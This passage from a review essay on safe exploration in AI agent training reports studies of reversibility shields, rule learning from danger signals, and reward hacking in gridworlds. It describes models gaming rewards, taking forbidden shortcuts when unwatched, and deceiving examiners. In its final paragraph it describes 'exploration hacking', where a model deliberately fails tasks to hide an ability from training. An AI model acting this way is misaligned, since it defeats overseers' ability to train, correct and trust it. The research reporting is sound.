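| Another action reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible only under certain conditions | w if they hold, otherwise 0 |
| Another action partly makes up for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| It is irreversible or has effects outside the system | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the record. A sequence's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, and POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose a customer can cancel a booking for a fee and w is 0.95. If the record lists the fee as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and POLAR allows the booking. If it lists the fee as a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and POLAR blocks the booking.

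Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. Average success improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.351 to 0.462 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but fell from 0.660 to 0.541 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. On the shop tasks, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B.

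These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm POLAR prevented. The drops in score are consistent with Achiam's objection that some irreversible actions are good, since an assistant that cannot take any irreversible action will struggle to serve customers. Kang and colleagues did not establish that this caused the drops.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that cannot be undone. An agent can exactly restore what it has changed only if a full copy of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to put it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message therefore does not undo it, because people may already have read it. The paper classifies 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models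 to tools. It puts 333 in the class that changes nothing and 115 in the class that cannot be undone.

They then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks by outsiders. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. Their system would have asked for human approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asks before any action that changes something. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating web pages as a possible way for data to leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

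The classifications are shaky. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 matched the original list, while 67 received a higher class and six a lower one. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their system has reduced harm in practice. Their experiments also show that it is difficult to know which actions are reversible. Restoring a saved copy of a file can wipe out a colleague's later edits, and a standard way to undo a commit in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, did not fully restore a merge in progress.

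Both systems work like the shields in the safe exploration literature, but they have been applied only to finished agents. POLAR does not change a model's weights, and Waghmare and Sufi worked from recordings. A developer could put either system around a model during training. This would add little in a sandbox, but it could help with a model such as Cursor's Composer, which learns from real users.

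### Learning rules from warnings

One experiment from April 2026 comes closer to the original problem, because the agent had to discover what was dangerous by acting. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five of DeepMind's gridworlds. The models had information about the layout and the effects of their moves, but not about what counted as unsafe. After each episode, they received their reward and one bit per step indicating whether that step had been dangerous.

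The models' weights never changed. Instead, after every three episodes the model reviewed what had happened and wrote rules for itself, which were all it carried into the next round. Each run had three rounds. The method aims for rules that earn as much reward as possible with no warnings:

maximise J_R(rules) subject to E[number of warnings] = 0

This is constrained reinforcement learning with a limit of zero, except that the model's reasoning takes the place of the learning algorithm.

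In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner earns a visible reward of 45, but a hidden penalty lowers the true score to 35. Pushing it sideways takes longer and scores 43 on both measures. After a few warnings, the models inferred that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and took the longer route. By the last round, Claude typically received no warnings in any of the five environments.

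The models did less well when they reflected on reward alone. In a boat race that Claude completed safely without reflection, scoring 20, its typical score fell to −10 when it reflected on reward. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but Claude's visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it may have adopted a bad theory instead. Reflecting on reward alone did help Gemini in a task where the agent is tempted to take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching, raising its typical score from 17 to 41.

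Gallego also gave Claude false warnings on half of the harmless steps. Claude's average score fell by 15%, but its score in the unsupervised shortcut task fell by 59%. Real warnings might be even harder to learn from because they could arrive late or not at all, and Gallego tested neither problem.

The agent still had to make mistakes to learn from them, because a warning came only after the dangerous step, but it made fewer. An agent that needs nine episodes has far fewer chances to cause harm than one that trains for a million steps, as DeepMind's agents did in 2017. This supports Alex Ray's view that learning from fewer attempts makes exploration safer, but learning quickly offers no protection when the first mistake is fatal. Gallego's five environments did not include the island environment, DeepMind's own test of safe exploration.

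### The gridworlds as a test of language models

Large language models can now cross that island almost perfectly without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave four large models only the map, the agent's identity and the possible moves. On the island, the models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points, with a maximum of about 45. They largely met DeepMind's requirement to avoid the water from the start, because they already knew enough to avoid it without trying it first, although they may also have read about the gridworlds in their training data.

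Reinforcement learning gave much worse results with smaller models. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO, with groups of four attempts, to train four versions of Qwen2.5 ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four did badly in the chosen environments before training. In the island environment, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water.

This happened because the reward subtracts one point for each step, and both the water and the goal end the episode. Suppose the agent wanders for all 50 steps in three attempts and drowns after five steps in the fourth. Counting only the step penalties, the rewards are −50, −50, −50 and −5. The average is −38.75 and the standard deviation is about 19.5, so drowning has an advantage of 33.75 / 19.5, or about 1.73. Since none of the attempts reached the goal, drowning has the highest reward, and GRPO makes it more likely. The largest model learned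 to reach the goal, but only in one of three runs.

In the boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrows on the track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 in visible reward, but their hidden score, which measures progress around the track, stayed near zero out of a possible 50 or so. In the task with the forbidden shortcut, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 in visible reward and 25 on the hidden score.

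Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure caused by competence. A language model can read the map and head straight for the nearest reward, so it settles on an early strategy before it has tried the safe one. They tested several remedies on this explanation:

- An algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps made no difference.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe strategy in the shortcut task.
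- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help either.
- A small bonus for varied output had almost no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

Their explanation fits the island best, since reaching the goal would have earned far more than drowning. It is less convincing for the other two failures. In the boat race, a large model that completed laps earned a visible reward of 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Gallego's figures for the shortcut task give the unsafe route 47 when nobody is watching and the safe route 41. Better exploration would not fix these two failures, which come mainly from the reward, because a model that had tried every route would still have had little or no reason to choose the safe one.

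The evidence has other limits. In a fourth environment, where the layout changes after training, the models improved steadily at every size. Çağatan and Zhao stopped two experiments with the largest model before training finished because they were too expensive. They trained no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and noted that no one had yet shown that the results apply to agents that write code or use tools.

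The researchers did not try to limit harm during training in any of these experiments. The models could take harmful actions as often as the algorithm allowed, and the researchers were interested in what the models learned from doing so. This is closer to the subject Hubinger proposed in 2020, how exploration affects a model's goals.

### Exploring motivations

A model can take the same action for different reasons, and training may reinforce the reason along with the action. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When Anthropic told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the misbehaviour in other situations disappeared.

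If this holds more generally, developers should pay attention to which motivations a model tries out during training as well as which actions. Suppose a model can pass a test either by solving the problem or by deceiving the examiner. Both earn the same reward, so whichever it tries first may become a habit. A sandbox would contain the damage from a failed attempt, but it wouldn't affect which motivation training strengthens.

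A capable model might also influence its own training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding behaviour that training would reinforce so that training cannot change the model in that direction. For example, a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately failing every task that required it.
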